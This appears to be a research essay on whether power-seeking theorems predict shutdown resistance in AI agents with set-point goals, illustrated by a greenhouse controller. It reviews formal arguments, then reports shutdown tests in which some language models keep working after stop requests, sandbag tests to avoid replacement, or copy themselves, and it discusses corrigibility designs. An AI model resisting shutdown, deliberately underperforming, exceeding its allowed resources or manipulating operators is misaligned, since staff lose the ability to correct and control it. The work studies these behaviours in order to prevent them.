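Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, extends the theory in a more useful way. Tarsney considers an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome, rather than one that adds up rewards over time. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes from the first point. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out only complete indifference.

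Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and something more. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to get there. Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can have no further effect, so the probabilities of future outcomes are then fixed. An agent that survives can usually get the same probabilities by doing nothing, and others by acting. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction for any goal, assuming that doing nothing has the same result as being destroyed.

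Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome instead of having an 8.3% chance of getting it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. To predict the choice, we need to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

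The limit matters less if an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't realistically gain that much control, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they may want.

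## Whether the theorems apply to set-point goals

The power-seeking theorems cover goals of every kind, including many with a single best outcome, but a set-point goal usually has several equally good ones. For an agent that has to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 22 °C, 19 °C is as good as 21 °C, and being off is as good as being on if the air would stay in range either way. A theorem about what "most" goals favour can therefore hold for set-point goals and still predict little, because many of them may favour neither being on nor being off.

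### Ten states and a range

A small count shows how this happens. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

An agent can move to any of ten states and stay there forever. Nine are running states, and the tenth is the off state, which it can't leave. A goal marks k of the ten states as in range. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in range and 0 for any other step, and it maximises average reward.

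With k = 1 there are ten possible goals. Nine make staying on strictly better, and the tenth, which puts only the off state in range, makes switching off strictly better. With k = 5 there are 252 goals. In 126 of them, the off state and four running states are in range, so the agent is indifferent between staying on and switching off. In the other 126, staying on is strictly better.

| States in range | Staying on better | Indifferent | Off better | If disturbances reach only a running agent |
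|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% favour staying on, 10% off |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% favour staying on, 20% off |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% favour staying on, 50% off |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% favour staying on, 90% off |

Without disturbances, Turner and colleagues' corollary about shutdown holds in every row, because their definition of "most" allows ties. With nine states in range, one in ten goals favours staying on, none favours the off state, and the rest favour neither. Under that definition, "most" goals favour staying on.

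Tarsney assumes that an indifferent agent picks between tied actions with equal probability. If the first choice is whether to stay on, such an agent switches off 45% of the time when nine states are in range. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes, like the one Turner and Tadepalli describe, would usually stay on without having any reason to. It switches off only 10% of the time, because eight of its nine acceptable outcomes are running states whenever the off state is acceptable too.

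The last column of the table covers disturbances that reach the agent only while it runs. In a greenhouse, these might be maintenance visits that let in cold air, or a faulty thermometer that makes the agent overheat the air. Suppose that in 1% of steps a disturbance puts a running agent in one of the nine running states at random, and the agent moves back at the next step. Every tie then favours switching off. The corollary no longer applies, because it requires that the agent be able to stay forever in at least one state other than the off state.

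If the disturbances affect only the switched-off greenhouse, every tie breaks in favour of staying on. Frost is an example when a running heater can cancel it. With nine states in range, all goals then favour staying on, whereas 90% favour the off state in the other case.

These percentages also don't show how much reward is at stake. In the last row with disturbances, an agent that does better when off gains only about 0.001 per step from being off, since a disturbance rarely lands on the single state that is out of range. An agent whose goal excludes the off state gains 1 per step by staying on. At γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are about 0.1 for the first agent and 100 for the second. Turner and colleagues point out that their own measures differ in a similar way, since the chance that an action is optimal behaves like a median, while POWER is an average.

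A wide tolerance range makes an agent less likely to have a reason to prevent shutdown, but doesn't weaken any reason it does have. When the off state is among the few states out of range, the agent loses as much by being off as an agent with a narrow range would. For example, switching off an agent that heats a greenhouse in January could let the temperature fall out of even a wide range.

### The theorems' assumptions and the greenhouse

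The proof by Krakovna and Kramar requires rewards that are never negative, but many set-point objectives are penalties. Turner and colleagues' theorems allow negative rewards, but they reveal little about an agent that receives a penalty of D at every step while it runs. If the designer scores the off state as zero, that state in effect counts as in range, so it no longer matters how many other goals exclude it.

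Permuting rewards also produces goals that nobody would write. For example, a goal might accept five of the 41 whole-degree temperatures from 0 to 40 °C. There are 749,398 ways to choose the five, but only 37 of them give an unbroken range. The rest have gaps, as in 3, 11, 17, 28 and 40 °C.

Suppose the unheated greenhouse would settle at 5 °C in winter. About 12% of all possible sets of target temperatures include 5 °C, so counting permutations gives 88% of goals favouring staying on. That figure is too low, because no range suitable for tomatoes includes 5 °C and every sensible goal therefore favours staying on. In a mild week in May, the unheated greenhouse might settle at 20 °C. The count still gives 88%, which is now far too high, since a target range of 18 to 22 °C gives the agent no reason to stay on.

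The theorems usually represent shutdown as a single state, but in the greenhouse it covers many situations. The agent might be off during a frost, off while a backup thermostat runs, or off for a weekend until the staff turn it back on. The weekend shutdown isn't a terminal state, and an average-reward agent has no reason to avoid a single temporary stop.

A more detailed model could include all the temperatures the weather would produce after switch-off. The theorem for average-reward agents would then apply only if the running agent could reproduce that pattern among other states, with the same share of time in each. Real weather is irregular enough that the agent could rarely meet this condition exactly.

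### Avoiding shutdown is not yet seeking power

In the paper that separates "Goal Realization" from "Goal Pursuit", Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. One is that even if the theorems applied, they would support a claim about shutdown. The argument that AI threatens humanity needs a different claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents would probably pursue some aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

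Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". Shutdown avoidance is usually part of the answer to the objection that people could just turn off an AI that tried to take over. It doesn't show that the AI would try to take over. An agent may protect its ability to achieve its goals because it wants to "benefit humanity, drink green tea, or save the whales".

Thorstad is right that the step from shutdown avoidance to catastrophe needs its own argument. A greenhouse agent can use a hidden battery to keep itself running and need nothing more. But the objection doesn't show that the agent will accept being switched off. If staff can't switch it off, they have lost control of their greenhouse, even if the agent never tries to control anything else.

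Thorstad also grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering people as necessary to prevent shutdown. On most readings of "keep it in range forever", a locked cupboard may be enough to prevent shutdown. The exception is an agent that maximises the chance that the air never leaves its range. If the air would leave its range without the agent, the agent has a reason to keep reducing people's ability to switch it off, as it would keep reducing any other lasting hazard.

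### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that designers could easily remove the threat the theorems identify. They could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. The agent might count sheep in one state and different sheep in another.

If Dreamland has 90 states and the agent has nine running states, then a goal that marks one of the 99 states at random favours Dreamland about 91% of the time. Turner and colleagues' method of counting therefore implies that most agents would enter Dreamland.

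Thorstad argues that this leaves the theorems' defenders with two unattractive options. They can accept the result, in which case designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the original argument that agents would tend to avoid the off state relied on such counts.

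The second answer is clearly right for a set-point agent. The greenhouse is equally cold however many kinds of sheep its computer counts, so every Dreamland state has the same D, and Dreamland gives this agent no reason to leave a freezing greenhouse. But the same reasoning also reduces the number of distinct running states. Thousands of arrangements of vents, lights and stored files may all leave the air at 20 °C, and they count as one state under the objective.

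A defender could count only outcomes that a goal might plausibly be about. If the agent's goal concerns the world outside its computer, a running agent can bring about many outcomes, while an agent in Dreamland leaves what happens in that world to others. This restriction isn't arbitrary, since Turner and Tadepalli already make their result depend on what the goal's parameters describe. It preserves a version of the counting argument and rules out the trick. But the defender must know something about the agent's goal before counting, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to require so little of that knowledge.

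The argument from goals that fit the training doesn't solve this problem. Krakovna and Kramar's proof swaps the reward of the off state with the reward of a state the running agent can revisit. An agent can revisit states in Dreamland too, so the swap can equally favour entering Dreamland.

### Goals the agent might have had

The remaining objection is that permuted goals are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values the off state at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of those values would lead it to stay on. Thorstad suggests that the theorems' defenders must mean that such an agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other sets of values.

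Thorstad doubts this, using the example of someone who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her. A person who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100 would prefer to rob her if the two values were swapped, but could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the person much more likely to be a criminal. Likewise, a designer who writes "18 to 22 °C" was not at risk of writing "5 °C" by accident.

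The best reply is in an earlier paper by Krakovna and Kramar. They count only goals that fit the agent's training, which are better candidates for what the agent might have learned than arbitrary permutations are.

Their result still assumes that the goal is picked at random from those that remain. Thorstad's point about the old lady also applies, since a system that learns values well from reasonably chosen training may extend them sensibly to new situations.

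For the greenhouse, there is reason to worry even if the goal is not chosen at random. If training never included a switch-off, at least three goals would fit the agent's behaviour equally well: keeping the air in range, keeping the thermometer reading in range, and keeping the air in range while the agent runs. Being off on a cold night can be bad under some of these goals but not others, and the training data cannot be used to tell which goal the agent has.

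The thermometer goal is plausible. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. We can't get a probability from three candidate goals, but we can use them to decide what to test. Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by including switch-offs in training and scoring the temperatures that follow.

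Thorstad expects systems based on language models to misread instructions less often. When told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A greenhouse agent built on such a model would probably understand that "keep it in range" allows for a pest treatment. But a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it will run a greenhouse, and an agent can understand an exception without having a goal that includes it.

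### A weak bias towards certainty

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies how an agent with random desires would tend to act. Each way the world could turn out gets an independent random value, and all the values have the same average. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. Random desires alone therefore don't favour staying on over switching off, as long as no later choices depend on which the agent picks.

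A bias appears when there are three or more actions. An action's expected value is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average varies less than a single random value does. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the action's expected value is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. The square root is 1 for an action with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for one with four. The more certain action has more extreme expected values, so it is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. These three actions have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best, the same figures as in an example of Gallow's.

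This applies to regulators because regulation leaves less to chance. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires would be slightly more likely to hold the greenhouse at some fixed temperature than to let the temperature vary with the weather. But how much an action leaves to chance depends on all its effects. Gallow notes that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending it. Similarly, locking out the staff might make the temperature more predictable but make everything else less predictable.

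A set-point agent has a different reason to avoid variation, which can be much stronger. If its penalty is D squared, a small steady deviation incurs less penalty than an occasional large one of the same average size. This reason follows from the objective without any assumption about random desires, and it covers only variation outside the range. The agent doesn't value certainty in itself, since it would rather have even odds of 5 °C and 20 °C than a certain 5 °C.

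Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might be offered a different prize each day and either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, an agent with random desires prefers the first one only 10% of the time, so it waits 90% of the time, as in the first row of the table above. A set-point agent that finds nine of the ten prizes equally acceptable usually has no such reason to wait.

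Even an agent with random desires can be biased towards options that leave it more choices later without being biased towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, the agent is more likely to play.

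The two biases can also conflict, because power-seeking plans tend to offer more choices but leave more to chance. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, which matters when staff want to change a set point. In the simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose between two outcomes, while changing them commits it to a third. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects the stronger claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a set-point agent is not irrational just because it accepts a new target. But a planner that scores all future temperatures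 by its present target still has a reason to refuse a new one.

Gallow warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these biases. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

### What power is worth to an agent already in range

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default. Gallow had objected that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that the formal results also imply that an agent may give something up for power, by accepting some risk to reach a more powerful position.

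The risk an agent would accept to gain power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose the best outcome has value 1, the worst has value 0, and success would give the agent absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that expects a value of 0.1 without this power would accept up to a 90% risk of the worst outcome to gain it, while one that expects 0.999 would accept at most a 0.1% risk. Tarsney therefore makes an exception for agents whose prospects without such power are already very good.

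An agent with a wide tolerance range is easy to please in Tarsney's sense. If it maximises time in range and its greenhouse is in range 99.9% of the time, it has almost nothing to gain from more power. It would mainly want protection against the few outcomes it finds bad, and shutdown may be one of them.

The same agent can be very hard to satisfy if its goal is to stay in range forever. Under a constant hazard, its chance of never leaving the range is zero, however wide the range is. If it maximises that chance, it would take any gamble that had some chance of giving it absolute power. So the width of the range is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is unless we also know how its objective treats time.

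Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If a group is ordering pizza and everyone would go along with any suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings. Likewise, a greenhouse agent and the greenhouse staff can both have power over the temperature while they all want 20 °C. Their interests conflict when the staff want 12 °C or want to turn the agent off.

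An agent might also be averse to seeking power. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents could still tend to seek power in general. The designer of a greenhouse agent knows something about its preferences, and can add a penalty for interference and test whether the trained system acts on it.

### What transfers and what needs its own argument

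Of this work, Tarsney's argument about survival transfers best to set-point goals, because it doesn't depend on counting goals. If a running agent can do nothing and leave the greenhouse exactly as it would be without the agent, then staying on is at least as good as being off for any objective that depends only on the temperature. The argument fails if running the agent itself causes disturbances, or if the objective scores the off state separately.

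"At least as good" allows for a tie, and a tie gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown. Staying on is strictly better only if the agent could improve on what would happen to the variable without it. The agent cannot improve on a perfect backup thermostat. If the backup fails 0.1% of the time and the agent could prevent some of those failures, the agent has a reason to stay on, though it gains at most 0.001 per step if it is scored by time in range.

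The percentages don't transfer to a particular greenhouse. There, we have to work out where the temperature would go after switch-off, how the objective scores that temperature, and how large a loss the agent would accept to change it. We also need evidence that the trained system learned that objective and not another one that fits the same training. On a January night with no backup, an agent that scores the real temperature has a strong reason to stay on, even though counting permutations gives its goal the same weight as any other.

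## What shutdown tests on language models show

Since 2025, several research groups have given language models a job, told them to stop partway through, and counted how often they carried on. Most models usually stop. When a model carries on, its stated reason is often that the job isn't finished, which is worrying for a set-point agent because its job never finishes. But almost all the tests use jobs that do end, so they are only partial evidence of how a set-point agent would behave.

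### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research ran the best-known test, reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, they warned the model in a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

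OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when explicitly told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

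All three models had the same task and instruction, so the gap between 0% and 72% must come from differences between the models, not from whether shutdown would hinder the task. Zhang and colleagues mention another of the group's findings, that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased resistance in models that already resisted.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the study provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. It used one task, in which no model could do serious harm, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe, but they matter less to a greenhouse owner, who needs to know whether one particular model will stop when asked.

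### Were the instructions unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority. At Google DeepMind, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version of the test. They used a stricter standard, under which the model complied only if its next action was the request that would shut it down. A model that inspected its environment before complying counted as a failure.

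| What the user told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, which comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The third version ranked shutdown above the task and explained how to comply. It included the explanation because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by issuing no more commands, which counted as a failure. In 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% of those in the second, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in tests of 500 episodes.

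Even after 1,000 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. If staff switch off a greenhouse agent once a week for ten years, a 0.3% chance of failure each time gives a 79% chance of at least one failure.

The Palisade team had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested those instructions in their version of the task and confirmed that they worked less well than their own wording. They concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, and they don't claim that theirs would work elsewhere.

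A critic commented on their post that they had refuted the wrong claim. The critic argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what the theory of instrumental reasons predicts, and needs no wish to survive. One of the authors replied by distinguishing a narrow case, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop the task it has just been given, from a general case, in which training has made it preserve itself whatever the task. The author thought the experiment gave no evidence of the general case. The critic answered that the distinction makes little difference to the danger, because a model could work out in each session that staying on helps it finish its task.

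The narrow case is enough for a set-point agent to resist shutdown. The greenhouse agent guards its switch on a January night only to keep the temperature in range. The author argues more convincingly that if a goal comes from the prompt, the owner can also put "shutdown comes first" in the prompt, which worked in these tests. The critic expected such instructions to affect only the behaviour they name. For example, an agent told to accept switch-off may still lock the greenhouse door.

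### Stop requests in recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown without inventing a new task. They took a record of an agent's work, cut it off at some point, inserted a stop request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing whether the request came from the trusted operator. They tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 trials.

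The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations with coding agents, the rate was 1.4%. The researchers also did a smaller set of runs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 with the signature check removed.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
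|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The runs without the check also left out any mention of a trusted operator, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the signature itself. In 77% of the failures in these runs, the model kept working and did not refuse.

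Distrusting an unsigned request can be sensible. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, and obeying these requests was a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. If a greenhouse agent obeyed every such request, anyone who could write to its files could stop it and let the tomatoes freeze.

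When models didn't comply with signed shutdown requests, some put the task first (12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the collection) or wrote that it was nearly finished (5% to 14%). Suspicion of the request was the most common reason on Terminal-Bench, at 39%. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in about half of the failures. Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, since 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one SWE-bench trial, Kimi K3 confirmed the request but postponed the shutdown because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it.

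Failures were rarest in all three collections when the request included an explanation that the team had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that many models were protecting the task, since a cancelled task no longer needs protecting. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the work to 1.2% near the end, when more models wrote that they had almost finished. The rate did not rise this way in the other two collections.

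Biyani and colleagues point out that they test only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. For an agent that plans years ahead, this kind of prevention may matter more than open refusal.

### What happens to the work afterwards

If a set-point agent's goal is to keep the real temperature in range, it should resist switch-off more when the greenhouse would go out of range without it. The *SurvAIval* tests by Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. In them, a simulated user leaves an agent to decide about its own shutdown or replacement. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the models tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the user needed. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates include agents that protested and then complied, so they aren't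 comparable with those from ShutdownMod.

In one pair of scenarios, the user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agents resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. In another set of scenarios, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited the task fell from 12% to about 6% when researchers lowered the chance that the work would fail without the agent. The backup thermostat should have the same effect on an agent that cares about the temperature.

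The agents also resisted budget cuts that would have removed an ordinary tool. They did so in 64% of episodes, compared with 51% when the cut would have removed the agent itself. An agent that relies on its heater might likewise resist losing the heater as much as being switched off.

Self-protection still had some effect. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. So a backup thermostat would probably reduce a language model's resistance without eliminating it.

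Whether the step would happen by default also mattered. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, 82% of the episodes with resistance ended without it, compared with fewer than half when the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered. A wall switch that cuts the power directly has an advantage over a message asking the agent to shut itself down, because the switch doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

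### Duties that never end

Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied with shutdown when it came after they had finished the task. The owner of a greenhouse agent can't rely on that result, because the agent's duty is ongoing, and if the agent treats that duty as a task, the task is never finished.

But a standing duty may also be easier to interrupt. An agent stopped just before it submits a week's work loses the whole week, whereas an agent managing a greenhouse keeps the credit for every hour already in range. It loses only the credit for later hours, and in mild weather it may lose nothing because the greenhouse may stay in range without it. The current tests could therefore overstate or understate how much a maintenance agent would resist shutdown.

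A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model has a maintenance task with no end and then faces shutdown, though a few come close.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, told agents to keep an online service "continuously available" while an outside process removed running copies of it. Many of the 21 models launched more copies than the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in nine of ten trials, but never in a companion task about handling heavy traffic. Qwen 2.5 72B launched too many copies in every trial of the companion task and in none of the trials with removals. Because the agent was itself one of the copies, keeping the service up was nearly the same as keeping itself running, and the test can't show which it was protecting. The duty also had an end, since the instructions defined it as complete once the service stayed available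 despite the removals.

In one version of the companion task, the researchers forbade agents to use extra resources. In that version, o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials without a threat of shutdown for failure, and in three of ten with the threat.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested set-point goals directly by asking two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the number then shifted randomly by between −5 and +3. The model lost points when the number was more than 10 away from the target, and earned a small reward for each unit it added. Other tests used two numbers or involved managing resources. The models often did well for tens of steps and then drifted, sometimes adding more and more even after they had long passed the target. These tasks had no off switch,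 but the drift suggests that some models would stop acting as set-point agents before anyone tried to switch them off.

Agents can also neglect a duty. *ReLiveGym* (2026) gives agents recurring jobs that last for weeks, such as sending a daily digest. One Claude Haiku agent worked normally for the first week and then slept for the next three. An agent like that might let staff switch it off, but only because it had stopped doing the job.

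### Testing what the agent controls

A better test could start from the work of William Powers, who argued that people and animals act in order to control what they sense. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, shows how much of a disturbance a control system lets through. If the system pushes back G units for every unit of error, the fraction of the disturbance that remains is

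1 / (1 + G)

In Powers's experiments, G was usually at least 30. With G = 30, a draught that would otherwise cool the greenhouse by 6 °C cools it by only about 0.2 °C.

Psychologists who build on this work use a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. As *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes it, the researcher guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and watches what the person does. If the person cancels the disturbance, that supports the guess; otherwise, the researcher makes a new one. According to *Ensoul* (2023), the procedure is the same for artificial systems.

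A disturbance test could distinguish between goals that look identical in normal use. Testers could warm a greenhouse agent's thermometer with a lamp to find out whether the agent controls the air temperature or the thermometer reading. An agent that controls the reading will let the air get cold. The disturbance has to be large enough to push the reading out of range if the agent doesn't respond.

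Powers also describes what happens when someone else does the work. Suppose a rat must press a lever five times for each pellet and keeps its intake at ten pellets an hour, which takes 50 presses an hour. If the experimenter adds four free pellets an hour, Powers's equation predicts 30 presses, and with ten free pellets it predicts none. A greenhouse agent that controls the temperature should likewise turn its heater down when somebody else heats the air. But if its goal is to be the one that keeps the air in range, it might not accept the help.

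To test for resistance to shutdown, testers would treat "the agent is running" as another variable the agent might control. They would announce a switch-off, give the agent simulated days to react, and see whether it tries to prevent the shutdown. Switching the agent off normally disturbs the temperature too, so they would also need a version in which a backup holds the air at 20 °C. They would also vary whether the agent's duty ends tonight, next month or never.

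| What the agent protects | If nobody heats after switch-off | If a backup holds 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| The air temperature | Resists, more so the longer the duty lasts | Accepts |
| Its own running | Resists | Resists |
| The completion of its job | Resists if the end date is still ahead | The same |
| The operator's instructions | Accepts a clear, verified request | Accepts a clear, verified request |

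The third row gives no prediction for a duty without an end date. The agent might treat such a duty as always unfinished, or as having no finish to protect, and we can only find out by testing. Testers could add a version in which staff remove the heater but leave the agent on. If the agent resists this as much as it resists shutdown, it is probably protecting the temperature.

Testers would first have to check that the agent can do the job for as long as the test lasts. Otherwise an agent that has drifted or become inactive will look as if it accepts shutdown. *Ensoul* also points out that the test for the controlled variable identifies only what a system is controlling during one task, not everything it could control or what would make it switch. An agent that accepts being switched off in a simulated January with a backup might still resist when the backup fails.

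Such a test would also need many runs, because most current models rarely resist shutdown. If an agent resisted 4% of the time without a backup and 1% with one, testers would need about 420 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

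## Designs that keep a set-point agent interruptible

Shortening an agent's time horizon can weaken its reason to prevent its own shutdown. A designer can also change how the agent treats its set point, being shut down or the staff's wishes.

### Letting the staff hold the set point

The simplest change is to measure D from the target the staff have currently entered on the panel. With this operator-held set point, D falls to zero during the pest treatment once the air reaches 12 °C, and the agent loses score if it keeps the air warm. A stop order can work the same way by changing the target to "agent off", so that D is zero only if the agent is off.

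Pihlakas claims that homeostatic agents are naturally corrigible, meaning that they readily let people correct them or switch them off. This claim relies partly on the agent resting once its variables are in range, but an agent that also counts future deviations would keep working to prevent them. Pihlakas also notes that control engineering allows set points to be changed. However, an agent with a fixed range is just as homeostatic, and it may have a reason to disable the controls people would use to change that range.

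An operator-held set point also gives the agent a reason to influence which target the staff choose. Suppose it expects an average deviation of 0.1 °C all winter, which at γ = 0.99 is worth −10. Persuading the staff to widen the range to 0 to 40 °C would make D zero without any heating, so the agent would gain 10. It would gain as much from a stop order, and might report a false fault to get one. If the designer scores obeying the stop order below −10, the agent has a reason to prevent the order instead. This is the dilemma of Thornley's First Theorem, applied to the stop order.

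Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, address what happens after the shutdown order is given. They make the agent's preference for shutdown depend on what the operator has said, and give the instruction lexical priority over the task. The greenhouse agent would first compare its options by whether they obey the order, and would use D only to break ties. If obeying instead earned an ordinary bonus of 500, an agent that would lose 990 by being off would still disobey, whereas under lexical priority it would obey however large the loss from frost.

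Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of preference would be hard for agents to learn from examples of people's choices. Taken literally, lexical priority also means that if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the relay will jam when staff give a stop order, avoiding that failure matters more to the agent than any temperature. The agent may then do best by making sure that nobody ever gives the order.

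The person giving the order therefore has to be part of the design. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse, given what the person knows.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on balance.

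An agent that meets all three conditions provably does the person at least as much good as harm on average. The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, for example by letting the old thermostat rust. A greenhouse agent with no backup in January may fail this condition even if it has done nothing wrong. The definition also permits some manipulation. The agent could persuade the staff to set an easier target, as long as it remained useful enough that they would not want to switch it off.

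Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. An agent that obeys the panel will also obey a mistyped target of 81 °C or one entered by an intruder.

### Compensating the agent for switch-off

Another approach keeps the set point but makes the agent indifferent to whether it is switched off. In utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Nate Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, the agent receives extra utility when someone switches it off, exactly equal to the utility it expects to lose.

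Let V(on) be the value of continuing, V(off) the value of being off, and p the chance of a switch-off. With a payment of V(on) − V(off), the agent's expected value is

(1 − p) × V(on) + p × [V(off) + V(on) − V(off)] = V(on)

The agent's expected score no longer depends on the chance p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. In the January greenhouse, V(on) is −10 and V(off) is −1,000, so the compensating reward is 990. In a mild week in May, when the air would stay in range by itself, the reward may be zero or slightly negative. This reward changes with the agent's own forecast, whereas a fixed score for the off state is right only in certain weather.

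The agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Carey and Everitt list three known failures: the agent need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure people give the right instruction, or avoid building other agents that resist correction. For example, the greenhouse agent would take a part from the relay behind the wall switch if the part would slightly improve the heater.

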